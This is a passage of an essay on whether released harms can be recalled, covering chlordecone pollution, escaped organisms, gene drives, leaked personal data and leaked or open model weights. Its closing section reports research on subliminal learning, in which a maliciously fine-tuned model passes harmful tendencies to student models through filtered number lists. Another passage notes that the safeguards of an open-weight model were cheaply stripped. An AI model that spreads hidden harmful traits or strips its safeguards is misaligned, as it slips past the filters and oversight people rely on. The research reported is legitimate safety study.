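Cabidoche, Achard, Cattan and colleagues (2009), in *Long-term pollution by chlordecone of tropical volcanic soils in the French West Indies*, made the estimate that French officials have quoted ever since. Their model assumes that chlordecone leaves the soil only when rainwater carries it down and away. The chemical clings to organic matter, so at any moment very little of it is dissolved. In simplified form, the share of the chemical that leaves in a year is

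D ÷ (M × C × K)

where D is the water that drains through a square metre of soil in the year, M is the mass of soil in that square metre down to the depth of ploughing, C is the fraction of the soil that is organic carbon, and K measures how strongly chlordecone prefers carbon to water. A soil with more carbon, or with carbon that binds the chemical more tightly, loses it more slowly.

Small differences in the share lost each year make a large difference to how long the chemical stays in the soil. At illustrative rates, a soil that loses 5% of its chlordecone a year takes about 90 years to lose 99% of it, while one that loses 1% a year takes about 460. The model's forecasts for the islands' three main soils follow the same pattern.

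| Soil | Where the chemical sits | Forecast duration of pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Nitisol | clay with little organic matter | 60 to 100 years |
| Ferralsol | older, weathered clay | 150 to 200 years |
| Andosol | young volcanic soil, rich in organic matter | 500 to 700 years |

The assumption that nothing breaks chlordecone down had some basis. Cabidoche and colleagues found that leaching alone, without any other loss, could account for the amounts they measured in andosols. They also ruled out scraping off the polluted layer, because deep ploughing had mixed the chemical too far down.

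Later work has weakened the assumption. Chevallier and colleagues (2019) found a range of chlordecone's breakdown products in the islands' soils and water, so at least some of it degrades. Comte and colleagues (2022) added a breakdown term to the model and fitted it to newer soil measurements. They estimated a half-life of about five years, which would clear most soils by the 2070s.

Saaidi and colleagues (2023) disputed the five-year half-life in *Is a dissipation half-life of 5 years for chlordecone in soils of the French West Indies relevant?* They saw possible biases in the soil data and the modelling, and thought the short half-life inconsistent with what has happened to the chemical since growers applied it. A simple calculation supports them. With a half-life of five years, a field last treated in 1993 would now hold about 1% of the chlordecone it held then. Some soils still have 1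 milligram per kilogram, so they would have had about 100 milligrams per kilogram in 1993. But growers applied roughly 3 kilograms per hectare a year, which over 21 years, even with no losses, adds up to only about 20 milligrams per kilogram in the top 30 centimetres. The short half-life could be right only if breakdown had sped up recently.

The long forecasts may be overestimates, since they ignore the breakdown of the chemical. But even under the most optimistic estimate, the soil would stay polluted for about eighty years after the last spraying.

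People on the islands take in chlordecone mainly through food. Root vegetables absorb it from the soil, and fish and shellfish pick it up from water that drains off the old plantations. The bananas it was used to protect take up very little. A French public health survey in 2013 and 2014 found chlordecone in the blood of more than 90% of adults. Multigner and colleagues (2010) found more prostate cancer among men in Guadeloupe with higher blood levels of it.

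The human body does eliminate chlordecone. Studies of the Hopewell workers found a half-life in blood of about 165 days, so someone who stopped eating contaminated food would lose around 80% in a year. But to avoid contaminated food, residents need to know where every yam and fish came from, perhaps for the rest of their lives. The authorities map polluted fields, test food and close some waters to fishing. These measures reduce the harm but don't clean the soil, and they will have to continue for as long as it stays polluted.

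### Resistance outlasts use

Resistance is a second kind of persistence, and it does not depend on how quickly the chemical breaks down. A spray kills the susceptible weeds or insects, and the survivors pass on the genes that saved them, so the resistant population is still there when farmers stop spraying. EPA made resistance the test for dicamba's second deadline, in 2021, but an expiry date can only stop resistance from spreading further, not make the weeds susceptible again.

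The effect is easiest to measure in medicine, where laboratories test bacteria routinely. British doctors cut their prescribing of sulphonamides, an old group of antibiotics, by about 97% during the 1990s, after regulators restricted the drugs because of side effects. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK despite national prescribing restriction* (Enne et al., 2001) compared samples of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a London hospital and found that 39.7% were resistant in 1991 and 46.0% in 1999. The rise could be chance, but resistance clearly did not fall. This is probably because sulphonamide resistance genes often sit on the same piece of DNA as genes that protect against other antibiotics, so bacteria carrying both survived when doctors used those other drugs.

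Resistance can also fade. Malawi stopped using the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993, and Kublin and colleagues (2003) found that the share of parasites with the main resistance mutation fell from 85% in 1992 to 13% in 2000. The mutation probably put parasites at a disadvantage once the drug was gone. Whether a chemical becomes useful again therefore depends on how much resistance harms the organism and on which other chemicals people keep using. A regulator can't know either when it grants the licence. Resistance takes longer to fade in weeds, because their seeds can lie dormant in the soil for years.

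### Which promises failed

In all three cases, the regulator made a written promise only about withdrawing the licence. That promise held for flubendiamide, though only after Bayer lost in court. It failed for dicamba, because EPA replaced the expiry dates with new approvals, and for chlordecone, because the provisional licence lasted long enough to become a full one. Nobody promised the other steps needed to reverse the pesticides' effects, and most of those steps were not taken.

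| | Withdrawal | Recovery of copies | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flubendiamide | Held after six months of dispute | Not attempted; farmers could use the remaining stock | Not attempted |
| Dicamba | Failed; use stopped for one season, after a court ruling | Not attempted; farmers could use existing stock after both rulings | Partial; Bayer agreed in 2020 to pay up to $400 million for drift claims, but dead trees take decades to replace |
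| Chlordecone | 21 years after the first licence | Impossible so far on the scale of whole plantations | Partial; blood levels fall only if people can avoid polluted food |

Restoration failed in every case. Dicamba would have been the easiest to undo, since the chemical is gone within weeks. But when each licence ended, farmers had already bought tolerant seed and still had resistant weeds to fight.

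## Living organisms released on a promise of containment

After farmers stop spraying a pesticide, the amount in the soil can only fall, even if it takes centuries. A released organism can keep increasing after the last release, so stopping releases may achieve nothing. To undo the release, crews have to remove the organisms faster than they breed until none are left. The people behind such releases have therefore rarely promised recovery, and have instead promised that the organism could not breed or that it could not escape.

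### Removal against growth

Suppose a population doubles every year, and crews remove a fixed share r of it before each breeding season. Next year's population is then 2 × (1 − r) times this year's. Removing half each year keeps the number constant, and removing less lets it grow. The table compares a starting population of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 objects that cannot breed, such as drums of waste.

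| Share removed each year | Organisms after 5 years | Organisms after 10 years | Drums after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,488 | 6,192 | 6 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 60% | 328 | 107 | none |
| 90% | none | none | none |

An effort that would clear nearly all the drums leaves six times as many organisms as there were at the start. If a population multiplies by R each year, crews must remove more than 1 − 1/R of it each year to shrink it. That threshold is two thirds for a population that triples and 90% for one that grows tenfold.

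Removal can also fail if it stops early. Crews who remove 60% a year for ten years get the population down to 107, but if their funding ends there, it passes 1,000 again within four years. Removing 60% also gets harder as the population shrinks, because crews must search the same ground for fewer organisms. Real populations don't grow at a fixed rate. Thinning a crowded one can make the survivors breed faster, while very small ones sometimes die out by chance. Crews have eradicated some populations, mostly on islands or when they started early.

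### Fish that were not supposed to breed

In 1963 the US Fish and Wildlife Service imported the grass carp, a large Asian fish that eats water plants, when officials were looking for alternatives to chemical weedkillers. Early importers believed it would not breed in American waters, because it spawns only in the deep channels of large rivers, in warm water with a strong current, after a sharp rise in water level. No official is known to have promised this in public, so it was at most an unstated assumption.

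Grass carp escaped before anyone had tested them. Kelly, Engle and colleagues (2011), in *History of Introductions and Governmental Involvement in Promoting the Use of Grass*, trace the first escape to the Service's own laboratory at Stuttgart, Arkansas, in 1966. Young fish could swim through the screens on the rearing troughs, and the laboratory's waste water drained towards the Mississippi. By 1971 fish hatched in 1966 had reached Illinois. In December that year the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission began stocking lakes that were open to other waters, and by the end of 1972 it had put 290,992 grass carp into 54 ponds and lakes. Kelly and colleagues argue that public agencies, not fish farms, let the carp out. One of Kelly's four co-authors ran a fish farm, but the dates support the argument, since private hatcheries received their first grass carp two years after the first reports from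 the wild.

Many states then banned fertile grass carp, and researchers looked for a sterile one. In 1983 they produced triploid grass carp, which have three sets of chromosomes instead of two and cannot have normal offspring. This time there was a stated promise, made in 1985 when Bob Stevens, the Service's chief of fisheries, wrote in an official opinion that stocking triploids in closed or open water "will result in no adverse impact on the environment". The Service set up an inspection programme the same year, and by 2006 producers had shipped more than 7.5 million certified triploids to about 30 states.

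Sterility is a good basis for a rollback claim, because the population eventually dies out if managers stop stocking sterile fish. That part of the promise seems to have held. But "no adverse impact" was a much broader promise. A grass carp can live for more than a decade and eats throughout. The State of Michigan describes a widely held view that the fish is an "all or nothing" control method, because it often strips out the plants that the rest of the lake depends on. Even a lake owner who stocks only sterile fish may have to wait years for the plants to return.

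The promise also depended on every fish in a shipment being sterile. Producers test each fish, and federal inspectors then retest a sample of 120 from each lot. If one fish in a hundred were fertile, the sample would include no fertile fish about three times in ten. If one in a thousand were fertile, that would happen almost nine times in ten, and 7.5 million fish would include 7,500 fertile ones. Nobody has shown that the rate was anywhere near that high, and producers had already removed the fertile fish they found. Still, a very small failure rate matters more in an organism that breeds than in a car part.

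The larger gap was that the promise covered only certified triploids, while some states went on allowing fertile fish, particularly where wild populations already existed. *Grass carp in the Great Lakes region* (2014) reported recent sightings of wild fertile grass carp in the Great Lakes basin. In February 2015, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Great Lakes Restoration Initiative Funds National Grass Carp Report* still gave the official view that the fish there were not part of a self-sustaining population. That summer, researchers collected grass carp eggs in the Sandusky River, an Ohio tributary of Lake Erie, where four young fish caught in 2012 had already pointed to natural breeding. A few successful spawnings don't make a population self-sustaining, so the official view was not strictly wrong. But by the time the evidence is strong enough to show that a population is self-sustaining,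 removal is much harder. The Service's *Grass Carp (Ctenopharyngodon idella) Ecological Risk Screening Summary* (2024) puts the species in its highest risk category.

### A virus on an island

The other common promise is isolation, which lets the organism breed but keeps it in one place. *Rabbit calicivirus*, by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a quarantine station the agency opened in March 1995 on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to test a virus that kills rabbits. Australia had an estimated 300 million rabbits, which had become resistant to an earlier virus, myxoma. CSIRO expected to release the new virus in 1998 if the tests went well.

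Staff fenced in rabbit warrens, checked the fences daily, tested the blood of wild rabbits outside the pens, and trapped and sprayed insects. The rabbit calicivirus still escaped after about six months. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. Warm weather from 18 to 20 September brought out more insects, which probably carried the virus from the experimental pens to uninfected rabbits elsewhere on the site. Light westerly winds were consistent with its eastward spread.

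The virus reached the Flinders Ranges within two weeks of arriving on the mainland. *The initial impact of rabbit hemorrhagic disease on European rabbit populations* (1998) recorded a 95% fall in rabbit numbers at one study site there during November. By December the virus had reached Queensland, and *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) found that it crossed the state at 91 kilometres a month or more. Animal People's *Sickness in Australia* (1996) gives a much faster speed of about 25 miles (40 kilometres) a day, which may describe its fastest jumps. The effect in Queensland varied widely, and one result showed an 81% rise in rabbit density.

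CSIRO's timetable strongly suggests an unstated assumption that the virus could be contained. Holding a trial in 1995 and making a decision in 1998 makes sense only if the virus could be kept on the island in the meantime, so that Australia could still decide against releasing it. The escape removed that choice. In 1996 the authorities began releasing the virus deliberately, understandably, since holding back could no longer keep it out of the country.

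Many farmers welcomed this, and the virus was meant to go to the mainland eventually, so the escape did less harm than it might have. But the virus could not be returned to quarantine. New Zealand turned down an application to import it in July 1997, but farmers smuggled it in, and by the end of August it was killing rabbits there.

### A grass that was not supposed to persist

Scotts, an American lawn-care company, worked with Monsanto to engineer creeping bentgrass, a fine-bladed grass used on golf greens. The new grass could survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. The rollback claim was a written condition of the trials. Under the rules of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that oversees engineered plants, Scotts had to run the trials so that neither the grass nor its offspring would persist in the environment.

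In 2002 Oregon's agriculture department set aside a control area of 11,569 acres near Madras, on the dry side of the mountains, across from the state's grass-seed farms. Growers planted about 420 acres of genetically modified bentgrass there. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, told High Country News (*Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*) that she had warned APHIS that allowing seed fields amounted to releasing the grass. Bentgrass is perennial, spreads by creeping stems, and has tiny seeds and windborne pollen.

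The fields flowered in June 2003. *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (Watrud, Lee and colleagues, 2004) describes how the researchers tracked the pollen. They put out ordinary bentgrass plants as detectors, grew seed from them in a greenhouse, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate and ran genetic tests on the survivors. The gene had reached 75 of the 138 detector plants and 29 of 69 bentgrass plants that were already growing wild. The farthest of these plants was about 13 miles beyond the edge of the control area, although most were within 1.3 miles. In August, two windstorms blew cut seed heads out of the fields.

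The growers destroyed the crop after that harvest, but escaped plants were already producing resistant seed, and the gene kept spreading. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, collected seed from non-resistant plants in and around the control area from 2003 to 2006 and found some resistant seedlings every year. Among ordinary creeping bentgrass, the share fell from 2.73% in 2003 to 0.25% in 2005 and zero in 2006, but these figures do not give a reliable trend because the sampled area varied from year to year. They also found that the gene had crossed into redtop, a related wild grass, and once into a grass of another genus.

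### How the clean-up duty ended

APHIS's *Noncompliance History* records two settlements with Scotts. In 2004 the company settled allegations that it had failed to report the wind-blown releases, and committed to extra control measures. In 2007 it agreed to pay $500,000, the largest penalty the agency could impose, over several alleged violations, including failing to ensure that the grass would not persist. The 2007 settlement also required three public workshops on handling such incidents, while Scotts continued to search for and remove escaped plants in Oregon.

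In 2010 landowners in Malheur County, in eastern Oregon, found that Roundup no longer killed the bentgrass in their irrigation ditches. The grass had probably come from trial fields across the Snake River in Idaho. Mallory-Smith noted that plants were still turning up near Madras after eight years and expected the same in Malheur, according to a press report republished as *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass* by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against engineered crops.

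Scotts made real progress. APHIS's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* (2016), an environmental impact statement, gives the results of the company's spring 2015 surveys. Readers can use them to calculate how much ground the crews had to cover for each plant they found.

| County | Acres surveyed | Resistant plants found | Acres searched per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson, Oregon | 86,263 | 116 | 744 |
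| Malheur, Oregon | 82,182 | 478 | 172 |
| Canyon, Idaho | 10,743 | 30 | 358 |

These numbers are low for an escape that was more than ten years old, but the last plants were hard to eliminate. Crews had to search 744 acres of Jefferson County to find them, and any plant they missed could produce more seed. APHIS conceded that eradication had "proven elusive". Scotts and Monsanto described the situation more favourably in their 2015 application to end regulation, writing that they had "successfully managed" the escaped plants for ten years. Both descriptions are accurate, but management has to continue indefinitely, and the written condition had been that the grass would not persist at all.

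By then Scotts had given up selling the grass and destroyed its commercial seed stock. In 2015 it agreed with APHIS not to market the grass and to keep controlling the escaped plants, which APHIS described as a ten-year commitment. According to High Country News, Scotts had to fund control for only three more years, and after that owed landowners technical advice and a website. Control reportedly cost $250,000 a year. Jerry Erstrom, who chaired the county weed board, proposed making Scotts put $4 million in escrow, enough for sixteen years at that rate, but this did not happen. In the Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows*, Scotts denied that it was walking away and said it was committed to a long-term plan with landowners.

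In January 2017 APHIS stopped regulating the grass. It argued in its *Record of Decision* that it could regulate an engineered plant only as a possible plant pest, meaning something like an insect, fungus or parasitic plant that injures other plants. It considered bentgrass a nuisance but not a pest, and so said it had "no legal basis" to continue. If that is right, the 2015 deal at least got something from Scotts before the agency lost its leverage over the company. Oregon's agriculture department rejected the conclusion, and Mallory-Smith called the outcome a whitewash.

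The harm has been modest. The grass clogs ditches and takes work to control, but by 2018 it had not cost farmers any export sales, and in 2017 Scotts had helped win approval for another herbicide that landowners could use around water. The farmers' objection was mainly about who pays. Scotts could afford to remove the bentgrass but was released from the duty while the plants were still growing, whereas StocaMine's operator kept a legal duty to remove waste after it could no longer afford to. Dan Andersen, a rancher on the working group that runs the clean-up with Scotts, thought they could control the grass but never get rid of it.

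### The cane toad: no promise to break

In 1935 Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released about 2,400 of their young to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to reduce the beetles. By common estimates there are now hundreds of millions of toads, and their poison kills native predators that try to eat them.

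No evidence has come to light that anyone promised to remove the cane toads, although their release is often described as the classic irreversible mistake. The bureau wanted the toads to multiply and spread through the cane fields, so recovering them would have defeated the purpose. Any rollback claim was at most an unstated assumption, and the evidence for that is thin. After the entomologist Walter Froggatt objected, federal officials banned further releases late in 1935, then lifted the ban the next year. A ban on new releases is a useful precaution only if the toads already released will stay few or local. Officials may have assumed they would, or may simply have paused releases while they considered the matter.

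The calculation above assumes a constant growth rate, but the toads spread faster over time. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) found that toads at the invasion front had longer legs, moved faster and had increased the front's annual advance about fivefold since the early decades. The fastest toads reach new ground first and breed with each other there. An eradication plan based on an organism's early behavior can therefore be too small later.

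### Gene drives and the promise of a second drive

A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a wild population. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, usually with the gene-cutting tool CRISPR, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If 1% of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect drive that does its carriers no harm, that share roughly doubles each generation at first, passing 90% after eight generations and 99% after nine. A gene drive, like the cane toad, is meant to spread, whereas the rabbit virus and the bentgrass escaped from places that were supposed to hold them.

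In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, Kevin Esvelt, Andrea Smidler and colleagues (2014) set out how to build such drives and how to counter one that did harm. Scientists could release a second, "reversal" drive, designed to cut out the DNA sequence that the first had inserted and put its own in that place. The reversal drive would spread by the same copying process, so nobody would have to catch every animal. They hedged this promise, and they made it before anyone had built a CRISPR drive in an animal. The second drive would also leave its own engineered DNA in the population, and they acknowledged that it might not undo ecological changes that had happened in the meantime.

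The idea worked in the laboratory in 2015, when DiCarlo, Chavez and colleagues, including Esvelt, overwrote one drive with another in yeast. Reversal is harder in a wild population because it also contains animals that neither drive has reached. In *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*, Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017) modelled several countermeasures over many generations and found none that guaranteed a return to the wild type, the population's original genetic form.

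A reversal drive that cuts only the first drive can fail to eliminate it, because the reversal drive runs out of targets as the first drive becomes rare. If the reversal drive also makes its carriers slightly less healthy, natural selection then favours wild animals over carriers of either drive. As wild animals recover, the remaining copies of the first drive spread through them, and the cycle restarts. For some parameter values, the model settles into a permanent mixture of wild type, first drive and reversal drive, sometimes after repeated swings. The outcome also depends on how many animals people release and when. Designers can avoid this cycle with an "immunizing" reversal drive, which also converts wild animals, but if it succeeds completely, no wild type remains.

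*Catch me if you can* (Girardin, Calvez and Débarre, 2019) accounts for geographic spread. In its model, a brake drive can eliminate the first drive, and then itself, only if the first drive at least halves its carriers' fitness (their success in surviving and reproducing). With a milder drive, both continue to spread across the landscape. The drives that burden the animals least would therefore be the hardest to reverse, and people would probably notice their harm last.

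These are models, and some laboratory results are more encouraging. Taxiarchi and colleagues (2021) added mosquitoes that make a CRISPR-disabling protein to cages where a drive was spreading, and this kept the drive from wiping out the caged population. The result is good evidence that people may be able to stop a drive, at least in a cage, but not that they can restore the original population, because the caged mosquitoes still carried engineered genes.

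Esvelt had changed his mind by the end of 2017. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, he and Neil Gemmell argued that building a standard self-spreading drive is much like creating a new invasive species. They advised against using one for conservation, which Esvelt had earlier promoted. Modelling that he published with George Church, another of the 2014 proposers, suggested that releasing even a few animals could spread a drive to most populations connected by occasional migration. Esvelt turned to drives that limit themselves. In a "daisy chain", the drive is split into several parts, and each part can drive only the next. The first part has nothing to drive it, so it disappears over time, followed by the others in turn. Whether this works outside the laboratory is unknown, but a drive that dies out by itself would not have to be caught after it had started spreading.

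As far as is publicly known, nobody had released an engineered gene drive into a wild population by late 2026. The best-known candidate, from the research group Target Malaria, eliminated caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations in a 2018 experiment. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ordered the group to end its work there, days after a small release of engineered male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive.

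## Copies in other people's hands: personal data and model weights

Unlike an escaped plant, a file multiplies only when somebody copies it, but copying takes almost no effort and a copy works as well as the original. Partial recovery therefore helps much less with files than with physical waste. Removing 99% of the drums from a mine removes roughly 99% of the hazard, but if 99 of the 100 people who have a file delete it, the last one can send it to all the others again the same day.

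Recovery works only if every copy is deleted, and that quickly becomes less likely as the number of holders rises. If each holder independently has a 95% chance of deleting all their copies, the chance that everyone does is 36% with twenty holders and 0.6% with a hundred. This also assumes that somebody has a list of the holders, but the original owner usually knows only the first few people who received the file.

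Outsiders also can't verify that every copy of a file has been deleted. An inspector can check only the machines they have access to, and a copy may remain on an old laptop or in a backup. People who ask for deletion therefore usually get a signed statement instead of proof.

### Facebook and the deletion certificates

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a Facebook app to collect the profiles of Americans who were paid to take a personality survey. The app also collected the profiles of their friends, who had never used it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million friends in its complaint, *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix* (2019). Kogan's company sold the data, with personality scores, to SCL Elections, a British firm whose American affiliate, Cambridge Analytica, profiled voters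 for political campaigns.

Facebook had already announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. In May, Kogan asked for permission to continue for longer, and Facebook refused. His company signed its contract with SCL in June and gathered the data during that year. As with EPA's existing-stocks orders, the withdrawal took effect only after the harm was done.

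In December 2015, after press reports about Cambridge Analytica, Facebook demanded that everyone who had received the data delete it and certify that they had done so. According to Facebook's statement, quoted in Business Insider's *Facebook suspends controversial data-analysis firm Cambridge Analytica from its platform*, Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and a former SCL employee, Christopher Wylie, all certified that they had. The rollback claim was therefore a written promise of complete deletion, signed by the data holders themselves.

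Facebook then behaved as though the matter was closed. According to the SEC (2019), the American financial regulator, Facebook's filings to investors kept describing misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk until March 2018. In 2017 the company told reporters that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. The SEC treated these statements as misleading, so they may be evidence of concealment more than of trust in the certificates.

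In its final letter to Parliament, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), described keyword searches that SCL staff had run on the company's servers in early 2016 to find and delete the data. Alexander Nix, the chief executive, did not sign SCL's certificate that the data had been "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage" until about April 2017, sixteen months after Facebook's demand. Around that date, employees were still running scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and backups, including a database named "kogan_import". The earlier searches had evidently missed copies, and emails showed that staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

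The regulator also found copies outside SCL, in Gmail accounts and on various servers, and evidence that Kogan's company had shared some of the data with Wylie's firm, Eunoia Technologies, and with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. Investigators examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material, but could not always tell whether a file came from Kogan's app. The regulator then required the holders it had contacted to certify that they had deleted the data, a method that had already failed for Facebook. Unlike Facebook, the regulator had search warrants, but it had no better way to prove that a file was gone. The FTC stated in December 2019 that individuals or other entities still had the data or models built from it.

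Those models were another obstacle. SCL had matched Kogan's data to its own voter files by name, date of birth and location, then used it to predict party loyalty and other traits. Deleting the original profiles would not have removed those predictions. *Opinion of the Commission* (Phillips, 2019) set out an FTC order requiring Cambridge Analytica to also destroy any algorithms or equations derived from the data. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint.

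When Facebook suspended SCL and Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, it denied that there had been a data breach, saying that nobody had hacked anything and everyone involved had consented (Grewal, 2018, *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*). Nobody had broken into Facebook's systems, but the app users' friends had not signed up to the app. The users themselves had agreed after the app assured them that it would not collect anything identifying, although it took their Facebook user IDs.

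The penalties were large, but they could not recover the copies. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier order about users' control of their privacy, and the SEC obtained $100 million over the misleading filings. Facebook paid a British fine of £500,000 without admitting liability, as ITPro reported. A court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Nix may not serve as a British company director for seven years. Facebook's British fine dealt more directly with the failed recovery than its US penalties did. According to DataIQ's *ICO confirms maximum £500,000 fine for Facebook*, the regulator found that Facebook had done too little after December 2015 to make sure the holders deleted the data.

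The data may have had less effect than the scandal led people to believe. The ICO thought SCL's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and concluded that Kogan's data, which covered American voters, could not have been used in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Model weights are also files. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to non-commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. The largest model took up about 120 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive.

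Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the weights, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. Within two weeks of the leak, programmers had compressed the smallest model to about 4 gigabytes, so it could run on a laptop. Compression also made copies harder to find. A website can block a known file by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but a compressed or retrained copy has a different checksum.

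Meta is not known to have promised that it could recall LLaMA. It approved applicants one by one to contain the model, much as fences were meant to contain the rabbits on Wardang Island, and a single careless or uncooperative recipient was enough to defeat this measure. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2. It is not known whether the leak influenced that decision.

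In April 2024, a Microsoft research team posted WizardLM-2 and removed it within about a day. The team said it had forgotten a required test for toxic output and would release the model again after running it, but no official re-release is known to have followed. People had already downloaded the weights and reposted them from their own accounts, and companies that sell access to open models kept offering WizardLM-2. Microsoft could do nothing about these copies because it had given people permission to share them.

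The team had released the main model under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that describes the rights it grants as perpetual and irrevocable. Many open-weight publishers use it or a similarly permissive one. They have made no rollback claim and have promised users the reverse. Some licences do contain a limited right of recovery. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users who break the terms to delete the weights if Meta ends the agreement. That clause has the same weakness as Facebook's certificates, because Meta would have to know who the users are and then take their word that they had deleted the weights.

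### What American firms would have to remove

By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open-weight models. In July a Washington Examiner opinion article, *China blows past America on AI* (2026), called Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 the best in the world. It also reported that the White House and Congress were considering bans or severe limits, which Silicon Valley mostly opposed. On 20 November 2026, after taking evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on how dependent American companies had become on such models.

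IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the most concrete details. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, one of which summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so an authority would have no sales records from which to compile a recall list.

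Replacing one Chinese open-weight model at one firm seems more likely to take months than years, provided that the firm knows what it is running. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee wrote that replacing a model "can take months of work", and DoorDash estimated six months for one model built into a larger system. In the press, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that it would take several years and billions of dollars. The committees used those figures for telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace, though they warned that AI was following the same pattern. They thought that finding the copies would be harder than replacing them, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing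 where it came from.

Switching models would in any case end only one firm's use at a time, and the weights would remain on the internet for anyone else. The committees cited an American developer's report in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as a model that Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. They put the cost of stripping out its safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST judged the model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. If a dangerous ability turns up after a release like this, defenders can strengthen the targets, but nobody can remove the ability from every copy.

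### The case for releasing weights anyway

People who publish weights have good reasons, and some of those reasons depend on nobody being able to recall the files. A company with its own copy of a model doesn't lose access if the developer withdraws it, as it could with a hosted model. Airbnb's customer data also stays on servers that Airbnb chooses, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. They also noted that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separately, and that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Such changes can restrict later versions, but a firm that holds an older model under an irrevocable licence can keep using it.

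The committees criticized Chinese models but called for American ones that companies could download and adapt. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) described the worry that cyber defenders would have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In August 2025, OpenAI had released open weights for a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019.

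Open weights also let outsiders study how models go wrong, and much of the research described below used them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its retraining service works.

None of this makes recall possible. A publisher can fairly argue that the benefits of a release outweigh the risk of a permanent mistake, and most have claimed nothing more. The argument fails only when it relies on the publisher being able to withdraw the release later.

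### Traits that pass through training data

A model can leave traces even if every copy of its weights disappears, because developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which is called distillation. Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023, was a LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the examples are still in circulation. The House committees reported that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models on a large scale, so keeping a model on its developer's servers does not stop others from collecting its outputs.

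One would expect a student model to pick up the style and opinions in the text it trains on. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le, James Chua and colleagues found that it can also pick up traits that the text does not mention, an effect they named subliminal learning. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model, in its instructions, that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
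3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining number lists.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named owls about 60% of the time, against 12% before training. In another version, the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on an ordinary model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reported that the effect also appeared when code or written-out mathematical reasoning replaced the number lists.

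Cloud's team explained this mathematically. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher differs from the student by a small change in those weights. Training the student to match any of the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated subjects, pushes the student's weights in roughly the same direction as that change. The student therefore picks up some of everything the change contained, including the preference for owls. The effect should then be weak between models with different starting weights, and the team found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

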